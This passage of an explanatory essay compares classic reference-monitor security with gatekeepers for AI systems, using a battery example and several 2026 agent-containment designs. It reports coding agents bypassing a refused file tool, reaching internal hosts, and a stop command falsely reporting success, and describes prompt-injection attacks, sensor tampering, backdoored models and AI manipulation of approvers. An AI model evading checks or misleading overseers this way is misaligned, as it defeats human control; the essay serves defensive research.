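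Only one of the two courses of events happens, so no sensor can compare them, and the world model has to supply the other. A runtime gatekeeper can calculate both for a single step, but harm that builds up over many steps again depends on the AI's later commands, and a guarantee against it requires a static proof. In the example, an AI that lets the battery overfill from 98 without discharging it does not violate the counterfactual specification. This is Rushby's fault of omission, and a separate requirement on the charge itself has to cover it.

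Dalrymple also wanted specifications to cover regret, which is how much worse a controller does than the best alternative. Nobody ran the alternatives, so evidence of low regret has to come from analysis of the model as well.

### Comparison with the access matrix

The gatekeeper has counterparts for the parts of the 1972 scheme, but none of them matches exactly.

| 1972 scheme | Gatekeeper | Where the match fails |
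|---|---|---|
| Subject: a user or a running program | The AI system | The battery check gives the same answer whoever proposes the command |
| Object: a file, program or device | The battery, and whatever else the world model describes | An action can affect things that the command does not name |
| Access matrix: a list of rights | The safety specification and the world model together | The gatekeeper has to predict an outcome, and the prediction may be wrong |
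| Mechanism: compares each request with the list | The proof checker, and the switch that passes or blocks a command | The checker also needs a certificate and an accurate reading of the charge |
| Refusal: the subject gets no access | The backup takes over | The battery's charge keeps changing after a refusal |

The greatest difference is in the access matrix. The monitor of 1972 only has to look up whether the right r is in the cell M(s, o). The gatekeeper lets the AI carry out command u exactly when

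0 ≤ x + u + d ≤ 100 for every d between −5 and 5.

The matrix defines who has which rights, so it cannot be factually wrong about them. Both the matrix and a safety specification may fail to reflect what the owners want. But the gatekeeper's rule also includes the factual claim that disturbances never exceed 5, which can be false. If a disturbance of 12 follows the command of +20, the battery reaches 102 even though the checker made no error.

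For something as simple as the battery, an engineer can remove most of the difference by working out the allowed range of commands for each charge in advance and storing it in a table. At charge x, the rule allows any command from 5 − x to 95 − x. The runtime check is then a lookup, much like reading a cell of the matrix. The engineer still has to use the world model's predictions to fill in the table. In 1972 someone also had to fill in the cells, but they were recording decisions about people's rights and did not need to predict how a physical system would behave.

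A matrix for files also has an entry for every object a program can reach, whereas the gatekeeper's model includes only the effects its author chooses. The model above leaves out temperature, so it cannot show whether charging the battery quickly makes it overheat. For reasons like this, Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could combine models from different fields. In his example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

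He also chose first applications that would be feasible to model. Scientists should already understand the subject in principle and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable. The difficulty should come mostly from the number of interacting parts. Electricity grids and supply chains may meet these conditions. The terrorist scenario is much harder to model because it depends on how people behave and on what an unfamiliar virus does in the body.

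### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would change international politics. He used a simple game theory model to argue that rival powers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They would have to believe that the research could make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years, and that the guaranteed systems would meanwhile yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

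The programme had three parts. The first would build a language for models and specifications, and a checker for certificates. The second would train AI systems to use these tools and meet the specifications. The third would deploy a gatekeeper in a real organisation. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* set out a plan for one team to carry out the main phase of the machine-learning work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

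ARIA cancelled this phase shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the team was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have found no application worth funding. ARIA redirected the phase's £18 million budget to the tools.

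The original tools were for proving things about controllers of physical systems, but the new plan also included verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems once used dedicated wires and now send their messages over the internet. He told ARIA that feedback comes much faster in information technology, which mattered because he expected AI to change society sooner.

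Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded him as director, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. The original aim had been to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than offering a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explains on its programme page that the advance of frontier AI had "falsified" the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects could finish their first phase. One project team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

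In her new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives up the political goal, at least for now, because she judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. She turns the programme towards making society more resilient, with the gatekeeper as one possible application among many. She describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The battery example uses the same arrangement. Because the certificate covers the combination, the main controller does not need its own proof.

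ARIA changed course before funding the main trials, because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely. Its decisions therefore do not show that a gatekeeper for a physical system would fail, and the programme provides little evidence on whether anyone can build a world model good enough to control a grid.

The turn to software makes the modelling problem easier, because people design computers and their software and can in principle describe everything that incoming data might make a computer do. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals (2026), backed by £20 million, concentrates on attacks carried out only by sending data to a machine. It excludes attacks through deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. A firewall is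 also closer to what Anderson had in mind, since it decides which messages may pass and does not have to predict how a battery will behave.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set out an eight-week cycle. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then independent attackers who have been able to watch the work spend a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team studies the attackers' report and chooses its next target. ARIA uses these attacks to look for problems a proof can miss: an incomplete specification, an attack the team did not consider, or an assumption about the trusted base that fails in practice.

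## Whether every effect passes the gatekeeper

Anderson required that the checking mechanism always be invoked. For a gatekeeper, this means that the AI must have no way to act on the world except through the check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that the AI cannot interact with the world directly, since "any output must be approved by the verifier". It also describes its approach as agnostic about which methods developers use to contain the AI.

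The two statements are compatible only if developers use some method of containment. A verifier only examines an AI system or an output and returns a judgement, so another device must pass or block commands to the battery, and the AI must have no way to reach the battery except through that device. In the formal definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system has four parts: a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions), a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, and the world model predicts the results of those actions. The definition therefore assumes that the AI can do nothing else, but none of the four parts ensures this.

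Dalrymple and colleagues contrasted their approach with "boxing", which limits the channels through which an AI can affect the world. Their approach verifies the AI's outputs. But if nothing limits the channels, an AI can act without asking for approval, so a gatekeeper needs boxing as well as verification.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* comes closer to Anderson's mediation requirement in a condition on the world model, which should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the safety specification. This makes mediation a modelling task, but a modeller would still have to find any cable the designers had forgotten and include the effects that travel through it.

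For the battery in the previous section, the gatekeeper's guarantee holds only if every command reaches the checker, the checked commands account for all of the AI's effects on the charge, and the charge does not change too much between the check and when the command takes effect.

### Commands that avoid the checker

At a charge of 70 MWh, the checker refuses the AI's command of +28 because the charge could exceed the limit of 100. Suppose the battery also has a maintenance connection, which engineers use to set the charging rate, and the AI's computer is on the same network. If the AI sends its command there, the battery may overfill even though the checker has made no mistake.

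The fix has to be made in the battery and its wiring, not in the checker. An engineer could remove the second connection, or make the battery accept only commands signed with a secret key that the gatekeeper holds. Rushby made the same point with the guard in the hallway, who is useless if the offices have connecting doors. An engineer can inspect all of a battery's few connections, but a general-purpose computer gives a program many ways to send a message or alter a file, and Schneider warned that a monitor's designer has to identify every one.

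### Effects the world model leaves out

Suppose the AI also sends text messages to the battery's operator, who can charge or discharge it by hand. The engineer routes these messages through the checker, so every output is checked. But the model, next charge = x + u + d, has no term for a message. The checker can only treat a message as a command of zero, predict a charge between 65 and 75, and let the message through. If the message wrongly reports a fault and the operator responds by adding 40 MWh, the charge will be at least 105.

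The world model could include the operator. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested describing people by the set of things they might do, without probabilities, and making the verifier cover every case. If the operator might move the charge by up to h in either direction after reading a message, the specification requires

x + h + 5 ≤ 100 and x − h − 5 ≥ 0.

At a charge of 70, h can be at most 25. At 50, the most favourable charge, it can be at most 45. If the operator can move the charge further than that, the checker must refuse every message, even harmless ones.

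With a model of how people respond to particular messages, the gatekeeper would let more messages through, but such a model would be very hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a model of human behaviour both interpretable and highly accurate. They also noted that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model.

The engineer could instead replace free text with a few fixed reports, such as the present charge and a fault code that the sensors must confirm. This would work for a battery, but it is boxing, because the safety comes from narrowing the channel, and the AI could no longer explain an unexpected problem. Even then, the timing of permitted commands could carry information, like the covert channels in security kernels.

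### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the checker approves a command of +20 at a charge of 70, but the command waits in a queue. Customers and solar panels keep changing the charge by up to 5 MWh per step, and no other command reaches the battery.

| Steps the command waits | Possible charge before the command | Possible charge after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 85 to 95 | within limits |
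| 1 | 65 to 75 | 80 to 100 | within limits |
| 2 | 60 to 80 | 75 to 105 | may overfill |

The approval remains valid after one step of delay but not after two. The error is applying a correct certificate to a state that no longer exists. The world model is not at fault, because every disturbance stays within its limits.

A gatekeeper can deal with this by checking again just before execution, or by requiring a proof that allows for the delay. Checking again shortens the gap but cannot close it, because a sensor reading is already slightly old when the checker uses it. A proof that allows for delay needs a safety margin, so it rules out some commands that would be safe if they took effect at once. For example, a command of +10 could wait three steps, while +25 could not wait at all.

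### Certificates checked only once

Dalrymple and colleagues included both static and runtime verification in their approach. A controller with a static certificate sends its commands without further checks. The verifier has then approved each output only in the sense that it has approved the rule that produces it.

Under Anderson's rule on exemptions, such a controller must itself be tamperproof and open to complete analysis. The simple controller that always commands half the difference between 60 and the present charge can be completely analyzed, since one line of algebra covers every case. So can the backup controller, whose commands also reach the battery without individual certificates. A neural network could qualify too, if a small proof checker could confirm a complete proof about it, however long the proof was.

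But the exemption applies only to what the proof covers. A proof about a neural network typically covers the function that turns readings into commands. The computer that runs the network also has an operating system, a network connection and software that loads new versions, and any of these could send a command that the function would never produce. Either the proof must cover them too, or a separate device must limit what the computer can send. In Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, the kernel also checked each program only once, but the proof covered the machine code itself and every memory access it could make.

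An update to the controller ends the exemption until someone verifies the new version. Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed giving approvals a time limit. When an approval expires, the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The time limit shortens the period each proof has to cover and limits how long a mistaken approval can do damage.

### Where coding agents check their actions

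In 2026, several groups applied the reference monitor to AI agents, which act by calling tools, or programs that read files, run commands or contact other computers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents, to see how far the agents had the protections of an operating system. The title of their paper, *Ring-0 by Default*, refers to the most privileged state of a processor.

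Only 11 mechanisms had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Another 26 had a weaker counterpart, which relied on the model obeying instructions or on a check that did not cover every route. Most of these verdicts are judgements based on documentation and design. The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched the earlier verdict for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed it for two.

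Each experiment ran in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the software around the model would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose the tool calls.

Li and colleagues found that the agents' access checks were built into individual tools rather than placed around the whole process. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the agent's most permissive mode, but the refusal covered only that tool. In all five runs with the real model, the agent wrote the file by another route, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The other route corresponds to the maintenance connection in the battery example.

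Checks on network access had the same gap. With the real model, Codex CLI reached a computer on the internal network in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one. Claude Code never did, but only because its model never tried, so the result doesn't show whether the barrier would have stopped it. Claude Code's stop command was also unreliable, reporting success while the process kept running. This matters because the monitors in Schneider's theorem enforce their rules by halting the program.

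These tests were small and covered particular product versions. A result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent, and the researchers measured whether barriers held, not how often attacks succeed. But a single gap shows that a check is not always invoked.

Many agents also receive their rules as text in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder. Li and colleagues concluded that such a rule cannot be a reference monitor. Only the model that proposed an action compares it with the rule, and the model may not follow the rule. The rule also arrives in the same input as web pages and files from strangers, and text in those may override it. Nobody can verify the rule's effect in advance, because the effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. A prompt may make good behaviour more likely, but a gatekeeper has to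 be outside the model.

The experiments show that putting a defence outside the model is not enough to stop an agent from bypassing it. In an audit of existing defences, Li and colleagues nevertheless marked several external ones as impossible to bypass, including hooks, which are programs that intercept tool calls. They graded the mechanism, but whether an agent can bypass it depends on how it is installed.

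### A check at the edge of the machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) moves the check from the agent's tools to the boundary of a small virtual machine in which the whole agent runs. The agent can change the user's project files only through a program on the host computer, and it can reach the network only through a proxy that the host controls. A third channel carries the user's task and the agent's answer. The monitor receives the same file operations and network requests whether the agent calls a tool or writes and runs a program, so it does not need a list of the agent's tools. The agent does not need to be modified.

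The monitor releases each effect, refuses it or holds it for a later decision. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient of a message, come from a source the operator trusts, and if the destination is allowed to receive the data. It holds everything else. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see. A held network request waits at the proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for example when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before sending the request.

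In one example, an agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many honest guides include the same step, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the program runs, it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses the request, and the held change is now clearly part of an attack. A second language model, or a person, makes the final decision on held effects and discards this one. Like the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, Kairos gains enforcement power by suppressing an event and possibly inserting it later.

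Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on three sets of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In AutoDojo, the attacker also rewrites the instructions over six rounds in response to the defence.

| Test and agent model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, with Kairos |
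|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Holding effects made the system usable. A stricter version that refused every effect the policy could not approve had about the same rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. Holding still reduced task completion when later steps depended on the held effect. On AgentDyn, defended agents under attack completed 37.1 percent of their tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for undefended agents.

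The scores measure how well Kairos decides about the effects that reach it, not whether every effect does. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no machine boundary to guard, and the researchers connected the monitor through an adapter that passed it every tool call. They did time the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request.

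A gatekeeper for the battery could make little use of holding commands while evidence accumulates, because an approved command of +20 is out of date after two steps. Holding is more useful for a change to a file, which can wait.

### Keeping the means to act from the agent

Another way to make a check unavoidable is to deny the agent the means to act on its own. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a system for agents that manage cloud computing. The agent has no credentials for changing anything, so it submits a proposal to a separate admission service, which issues a signed certificate if it approves the change. The broker checks the certificate, creates a temporary credential limited to that change, and carries out the change.

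In the running example, an agent asks to open a firewall port for a new service, and the admission service approves the request. Before the change takes effect, someone takes that part of the network out of use. The broker compares the live state of the network with the state recorded in the certificate, finds that they differ too much and refuses the request. The broker also checks that the request matches the certificate exactly, that nobody has used the certificate before, and that neither the policy nor the approval has since changed.

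This check of the live state was the slowest step on Amazon's cloud, where it took 85 of the 137 milliseconds that the broker typically added to a change. On Kubernetes, a system for running applications on many computers, it took 12 of 28 milliseconds. Such delays hardly matter for a firewall rule, but He and Yu said the broker would be too slow for control loops that run in microseconds.

Some gaps remain. Cloud services may report a change late, so the broker can compare a certificate with an outdated picture of the network. When an administrator withdrew all outstanding approvals, up to 5.2 seconds passed before the broker rejected every request. Amazon's temporary credentials also last at least 15 minutes, so they stay valid after the check that justified them, although their limits still apply.

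*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the decision from its use. In its specification, a favourable decision carries no authority by itself, but it can support a separate grant for one exact action. The system checks current conditions again when the agent uses the grant, and each grant works only once. In each of 100 trials of the paper's small reference program, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant led to exactly one success.

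### A proof with every action

Of these designs, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes the one closest to the battery's gatekeeper. The agent must supply a formal proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock forms the statement to be proved, checks the proof and only then makes the call. The Airlock also holds whatever the contract protects. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the passport, and the agent never receives its contents. If a malicious email asks for the passport, the agent cannot prove that the sender is the approved consulate, so the Airlock does not send the passport.

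Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting from state s, may pass through or end in state s′. The contract has a condition C that must always hold. To make the call, the agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′).

For the battery, s is the present charge, i is the command, D allows for disturbances of up to 5, and C requires a charge between 0 and 100. The gatekeeper already applies this rule. Ciliberto and colleagues added requirements that close three gaps in it.

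One gap is that a safety proof can succeed for a call that the model does not describe. If the battery's model covered only commands up to 40, it would predict no results for a command of +60. It would then be true that every predicted charge is within the limits, because there would be no predicted charges. The agent must therefore also prove that the model allows at least one result for the call.

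If the agent sees only part of the state, it has to prove that the call is safe in every state that fits what it sees. If the battery reported its charge to the nearest 10, a reading of 70 could mean anything from 65 to 75. A command of +20 would still pass, since the highest possible charge is exactly 100, but +21 would not.

The last gap comes from delay. While the agent prepares a proof and the Airlock checks it, the Airlock keeps running its own control program, which does the same job as the battery's backup. The agent states how many control steps its call may wait, and its proof must cover every state those steps could produce. If the wait exceeds that limit, the Airlock does not make the call.

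A good control program can make approvals last longer. With no control, the approval for +20 was out of date after two steps. If the backup instead moves the charge towards 50 by up to 10 MWh in each step while the command waits, a charge that starts at 70 stays between 45 and 70. Adding 20 then leaves it between 60 and 95, however long the wait.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold at every instant, whatever the agent requests, even if the agent is malicious. They formalised the work in the proof assistant Lean. Their "state" consists of what the tools would report, so a further argument is needed to show that those reports match the world. In the battery example, a faulty sensor could report a charge that satisfies the contract when the real charge does not.

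### Mediation as a premise

None of these four designs comes with a proof that a deployed system checks every effect. Wu and colleagues said that their specification does not establish complete mediation, which depends on how someone installs the system. The other three groups made stronger claims, but each claim relies on an assumption about containment.

Hempel and colleagues guaranteed that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the monitor, provided that the monitored channels are the only ways out. This guarantee does little more than restate its premise, but the design is useful because the premise concerns a few channels at the edge of a machine, which an engineer can inspect far more easily than everything an agent might do inside it. Hempel and colleagues set aside escape from the virtual machine, covert channels and harm that comes only from the text of the agent's answer.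 Harm from the message to the battery's operator is of this last kind.

Hempel and colleagues also exempted traffic to the provider of the agent's language model. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so Kairos logs this traffic and releases it without a decision. They assumed that the provider does not work with the attacker. By Anderson's rule, the exempted provider becomes part of the security apparatus, and it is far too large to analyse completely. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for the exemption.

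He and Yu sketched a proof that an agent cannot change a production system without a valid certificate. To rule out an agent going around the broker, they assumed that the agent has no credentials of its own and that the cloud service rejects everyone except the broker. They also tested nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker rejected them all. But these requests all reached the broker or its associated checks, so the tests did not show whether an agent in an ordinary company's cloud could find a forgotten credential and avoid the broker altogether.

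The broker also has an emergency path, which lets authorised people make changes without an ordinary certificate. He and Yu excluded this path from their theorem on the grounds that agents cannot use its credentials. But an agent may still be able to send messages to the people who can use them. If so, those people are in the same position as the battery's operator, and under Anderson's rule both they and the emergency path would be part of what the owner has to trust.

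Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem is the strongest because it holds for every possible agent. It assumes that the Airlock isolates the agent and that the contract's tools are the agent's only channel to the world, so it needs no assumption about the agent's intentions. A contract's signers can use cryptographic evidence to confirm which software the Airlock is running, but the evidence doesn't show that the software and its hardware leave the agent no other channel.

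Engineers could prove part of this premise with a separation kernel like Rushby's, and seL4 kept its partitions apart in the HACMS trials. Putting an AI system in one partition and a checker in another, with a single channel between them, would give a gatekeeper much better evidence of mediation than any of the 2026 designs has. The proof would still assume that the hardware works, and it would have to cover the provider's servers if the model ran there. It would not cover anything outside the computers, so someone would still have to inspect the battery for a second connection and decide what the AI may write to the operator.

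## Whether the gatekeeper can be tampered with

Even if every command to the battery goes through the checker, an adversary, whether a person or the AI itself, may be able to change the checker's answer. When Anderson required a tamperproof mechanism, he mainly had to protect a program and its list of authorisations. A gatekeeper also depends on measurements and a world model, which gives an adversary more to alter.

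| Part of the battery's gatekeeper | Who normally has access | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's code | Its programmers and whoever installs updates | Make it accept certificates that prove nothing |
| Safety specification | The owners and any AI that helps write it | Raise the upper limit from 100 to 120 |
| World model | Engineers, any AI that helps write it, and whoever supplies its data | Make disturbances look smaller than they are |
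| Charge reading | The meter's maker, maintenance staff and anyone on its network | Start the calculation from the wrong charge |
| Build chain (the tools that turn source code into a running program) | Toolmakers and whoever runs the build computers | Make the program differ from the source that people checked |
| Hardware | Chip designers, factories and anyone who can reach the machine | Alter the contents of memory or skip the check |
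| People who approve changes | Colleagues, outsiders and any AI that writes to them | Let through any of the changes above |

The checker's code is the part that engineers know best how to protect. If they run the AI and the checker as separate processes, the processor's memory protection stops the AI from writing to the checker's memory. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a proof for the software around an AI agent. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any value, and shows that the software enforces its safety rules whatever the value is. The paper applies this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. A similar proof for the battery's checker would hold however capable the AI was.

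The checker's records need the same protection as its code. In the second volume, Anderson was wary of the Burroughs 6700 computer because user programs could reach some of the descriptors that recorded what each program was allowed to use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that an operating system could save time by keeping a list of the proofs it had already checked. Anyone who could add to that list could get a program accepted without a proof.

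A designer can move such records into protected memory, but the charge reading has to come from outside and change at every step. Memory protection cannot ensure that a number arriving through a permitted channel is true.

### False readings

Suppose the battery really holds 90 MWh but its meter reports 70. The AI proposes +20. The checker calculates that the next charge will be between 85 and 95 and approves the command, but the real charge ends up between 105 and 115. Nobody has tampered with the checker, and the certificate is valid for the number the checker received.

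The backup controller does not help if it uses the same meter. If the meter reads 30 when the charge is 90, the backup adds 10 to bring the charge closer to 50, and the battery ends up between 95 and 105.

The runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model, catches only some false readings. After a command of +20 at a reported charge of 70, it accepts readings between 85 and 95. It would flag a meter stuck at 70 but not a false reading of 90. It could also miss an error that grew by 5 MWh per step, since the model allows disturbances of that size. If there were no real disturbances, the reading could be 20 MWh too low after four steps without triggering an alarm.

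Anderson had seen a similar weakness in computer networks. One computer accepted messages from another on the questionable assumption that the sender was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using several sensors and checking that they agree. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual calculation for redundant parts. If two components each fail at most once in n times, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² times. Two meters that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million. This is a good argument about accidents, but an adversary who can reach one meter can often reach the other, especially if the meters share a network or a maintenance crew.

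Against an adversary, the more useful question is how many meters must be intact. With three meters, the checker could use the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two intact meters' readings if only one meter has been tampered with. If the intact meters read 89 and 91 and the third reads 70, the checker would use 89 and refuse +20. An adversary who controlled two of the meters could still deceive it.

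Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted sensors to sign their readings cryptographically. A signature shows which meter produced a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the meter measured the right thing, since someone could have connected it to a different battery. Their ideas for programs that expire on a set date and hardware that works only in a set place have the same limit, because they depend on a trustworthy clock and a trustworthy location sensor.

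Random numbers are another input that the AI must not control. Some of the certificates that Dalrymple explored for ARIA record calculations that estimate a probability by random sampling. An AI that chose these numbers could pick samples in which the rare harmful outcomes never occurred, so the checker would have to confirm that the numbers matched a public source of randomness.

### AI systems that help write the rules

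In 1972 the access rules came from an external authority. Anderson's panel expected the rules to change often, but people were to make the decisions.

In ARIA's design, Dalrymple planned for AI "copilots" of roughly human ability to develop the world model and specification under the supervision of human experts. The copilots would extract physical measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take equations from scientific papers, and update the model with data from the running system. They would also propose corrections to data that looked implausible. The models could serve as the "root of trust" for certificates only after teams of human auditors had approved them.

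Dalrymple planned to train both the copilots and the AI that the gatekeeper checks from copies of a frontier model, so if the original model had a hidden flaw, all the copilots might inherit it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone can plant a trap door in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. ARIA cancelled the phase that would have trained these copies, but Nora Ammann's plan of May 2026 still has people and AI agents write models and specifications together.

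Suppose an AI assistant reviews a year of the battery's records and proposes reducing the largest disturbance in the model from 5 MWh to 2. If someone has deleted the biggest disturbances from the records, the proposal looks well founded. With that change, the checker would approve a command of +28 at a charge of 70, because 70 + 28 + 2 = 100, even though the real worst case is still 103. An honest mistake could do the same damage, but an adversary can choose the error that allows a particular command.

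### Audit, versions and proofs

Human audit is the main defence against such a change. An engineer who knows the local grid may remember larger disturbances and reject the proposal. This is much harder when AI agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Ammann therefore wants tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions and direct auditors to what most needs their attention. But if an AI system selects what auditors see, they may miss problems in whatever it leaves out. Ammann acknowledges that the value of AI help depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

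Some kinds of help from an AI require less trust in it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, and the same method works for two versions of a world model. For the battery, the AI might report that at a charge of 70 the old model rules out +28 and the new one allows it. An engineer can confirm this with simple arithmetic, without trusting the AI. If the AI reports no differences, though, the engineer learns little unless the AI also proves that there are none.

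Ammann also wants a database that keeps every version of a model, including abandoned ones, and records where each came from. An auditor could then find out who had reduced the disturbance range, see what data they had used, and restore the old range. But the database does not stop the bad change from taking effect, and restoring the old range does not repair a battery that was overcharged in the meantime.

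Old versions of the specification are also a risk. Suppose the battery has aged and the owners have lowered its upper limit from 100 to 90. At a charge of 70, the current specification forbids a command of +20 because the charge might reach 95. If an adversary restores the earlier specification, which carries genuine approvals, the checker will accept the command. The gatekeeper must therefore confirm that it is using the current version. This takes some care in Ammann's design because each agent works on its own copy of the database and the copies synchronise later.

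The database could also accept certain entries only with a proof. Anything it stored as a theorem would then be true, as long as the proof checker and the axioms were sound. For example, an AI agent could not store the theorem that the backup always keeps the model battery within its limits if that were false. But "disturbances never exceed 2 MWh" is an assumption about customers and solar panels that does not follow from the existing model, so a proof requirement cannot settle whether to accept it.

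Proofs could still help sort changes to the model. The database could automatically accept a new model if a proof showed that it allowed every disturbance the old one did. Widening the range from 5 to 6 would qualify, since it could only make the gatekeeper stricter. Narrowing it to 2 would go to a human auditor. But an adversary could abuse this rule by widening the range to 51. The possible next charges would then span 102 MWh, so no command could pass, and the battery would depend entirely on its backup.

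### The people who approve changes

All these safeguards leave someone with the power to approve a change. Tegmark and Omohundro thought advanced AI would probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They also thought that giving a small group great power would make its members targets. They proposed that secure hardware enforce formal rules for changing other rules, such as a precisely defined vote.

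A vote helps most when the voters judge independently. If three of five engineers must approve each change to the battery's model, an adversary has to bribe three people instead of one. But if all five rely on the same AI-written summary, one misleading summary may be enough.

Anderson's panel relied on vetting and wanted people with full security clearance to write the security functions in a protected environment. Clearance makes disloyalty less likely, but it does little to stop a loyal engineer from approving a harmful change because the explanation was convincing.

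### Trap doors in the build chain

The program that runs may differ from the source code that people approved. Anderson's panel wanted the builders of a secure system either to certify that their compilers had no trap doors or to check the compilers' output independently. It also warned that manufacturers maintained the software on nearly all existing systems, so the Air Force could not guarantee that nobody had added a trap door.

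Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, explained why a compiler is a valuable target. A trap door in compiled code is invisible to someone reading the source, but it disappears when the owners recompile the system. A trap door in the compiler can put it back whenever they recompile, even if they recompile the entire system. Proof-carrying code and Appel and colleagues' short checker allow the compiled code itself to be checked, so the owners don't have to trust the compiler.

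A neural network adds another step, because other software has to turn the mathematical function in the proof into a program for a particular processor. Dalrymple set a "stretch goal" of packaging networks as programs with high assurance that each program computed exactly the verified function.

The simple controller, for example, commands half the difference between 60 and the present charge. At a charge of 90 it should command −15, leaving the battery between 70 and 80. If the packaging software reverses one sign, the program commands +15 and the battery ends up between 100 and 110. The proof is still valid for the original function, but it does not apply to this program.

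ARIA's packaging would prevent such an error, whether from a bug or a trap door, if the assurance covered the final machine code. It would not stop someone from replacing the program afterwards. A related problem, which Ammann describes as still open in 2026, is how to give people who receive a proof from another organisation good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. She thinks existing work on supply-chain security and protected hardware could help but needs adapting.

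A runtime check makes the AI's packaging less important, because the checker tests every command no matter which program produced it. The checker and the backup controller still need trustworthy packaging, because nothing else tests their decisions.

### Hardware that reveals tampering

Anderson's panel was willing to assume that hardware worked because faults had rarely affected security. But the panel's experience was with accidental faults, and an adversary can cause some faults deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

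*RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) describes a weakness in modern memory chips. When a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory, bits in neighbouring rows can change. In 2015 researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use this effect to gain the privileges of an operating-system kernel. *SoK* (2022), a survey of these attacks and the defences against them, notes that the attacks can defeat the hardware's separation between programs even when the software has no flaws.

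One changed bit could disable the battery's checker. A computer might store the upper limit of 100 as the binary number 01100100. If the first bit changes from 0 to 1, the limit becomes 228. A proof that the AI cannot write to the checker's memory would not rule this out, because the proof assumes that memory keeps the values programs store there.

Defences exist in both software and memory chips. But newer chips may tolerate fewer accesses before neighbouring bits change, so a defence that works on one generation may fail on the next.

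Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof-checking devices to be mathematically proven to resist specified physical attacks. Each device would have sensors for signs of interference, such as changes in temperature, pressure or magnetic field. If it detected an attack, it would warn other devices on the network and erase its cryptographic keys.

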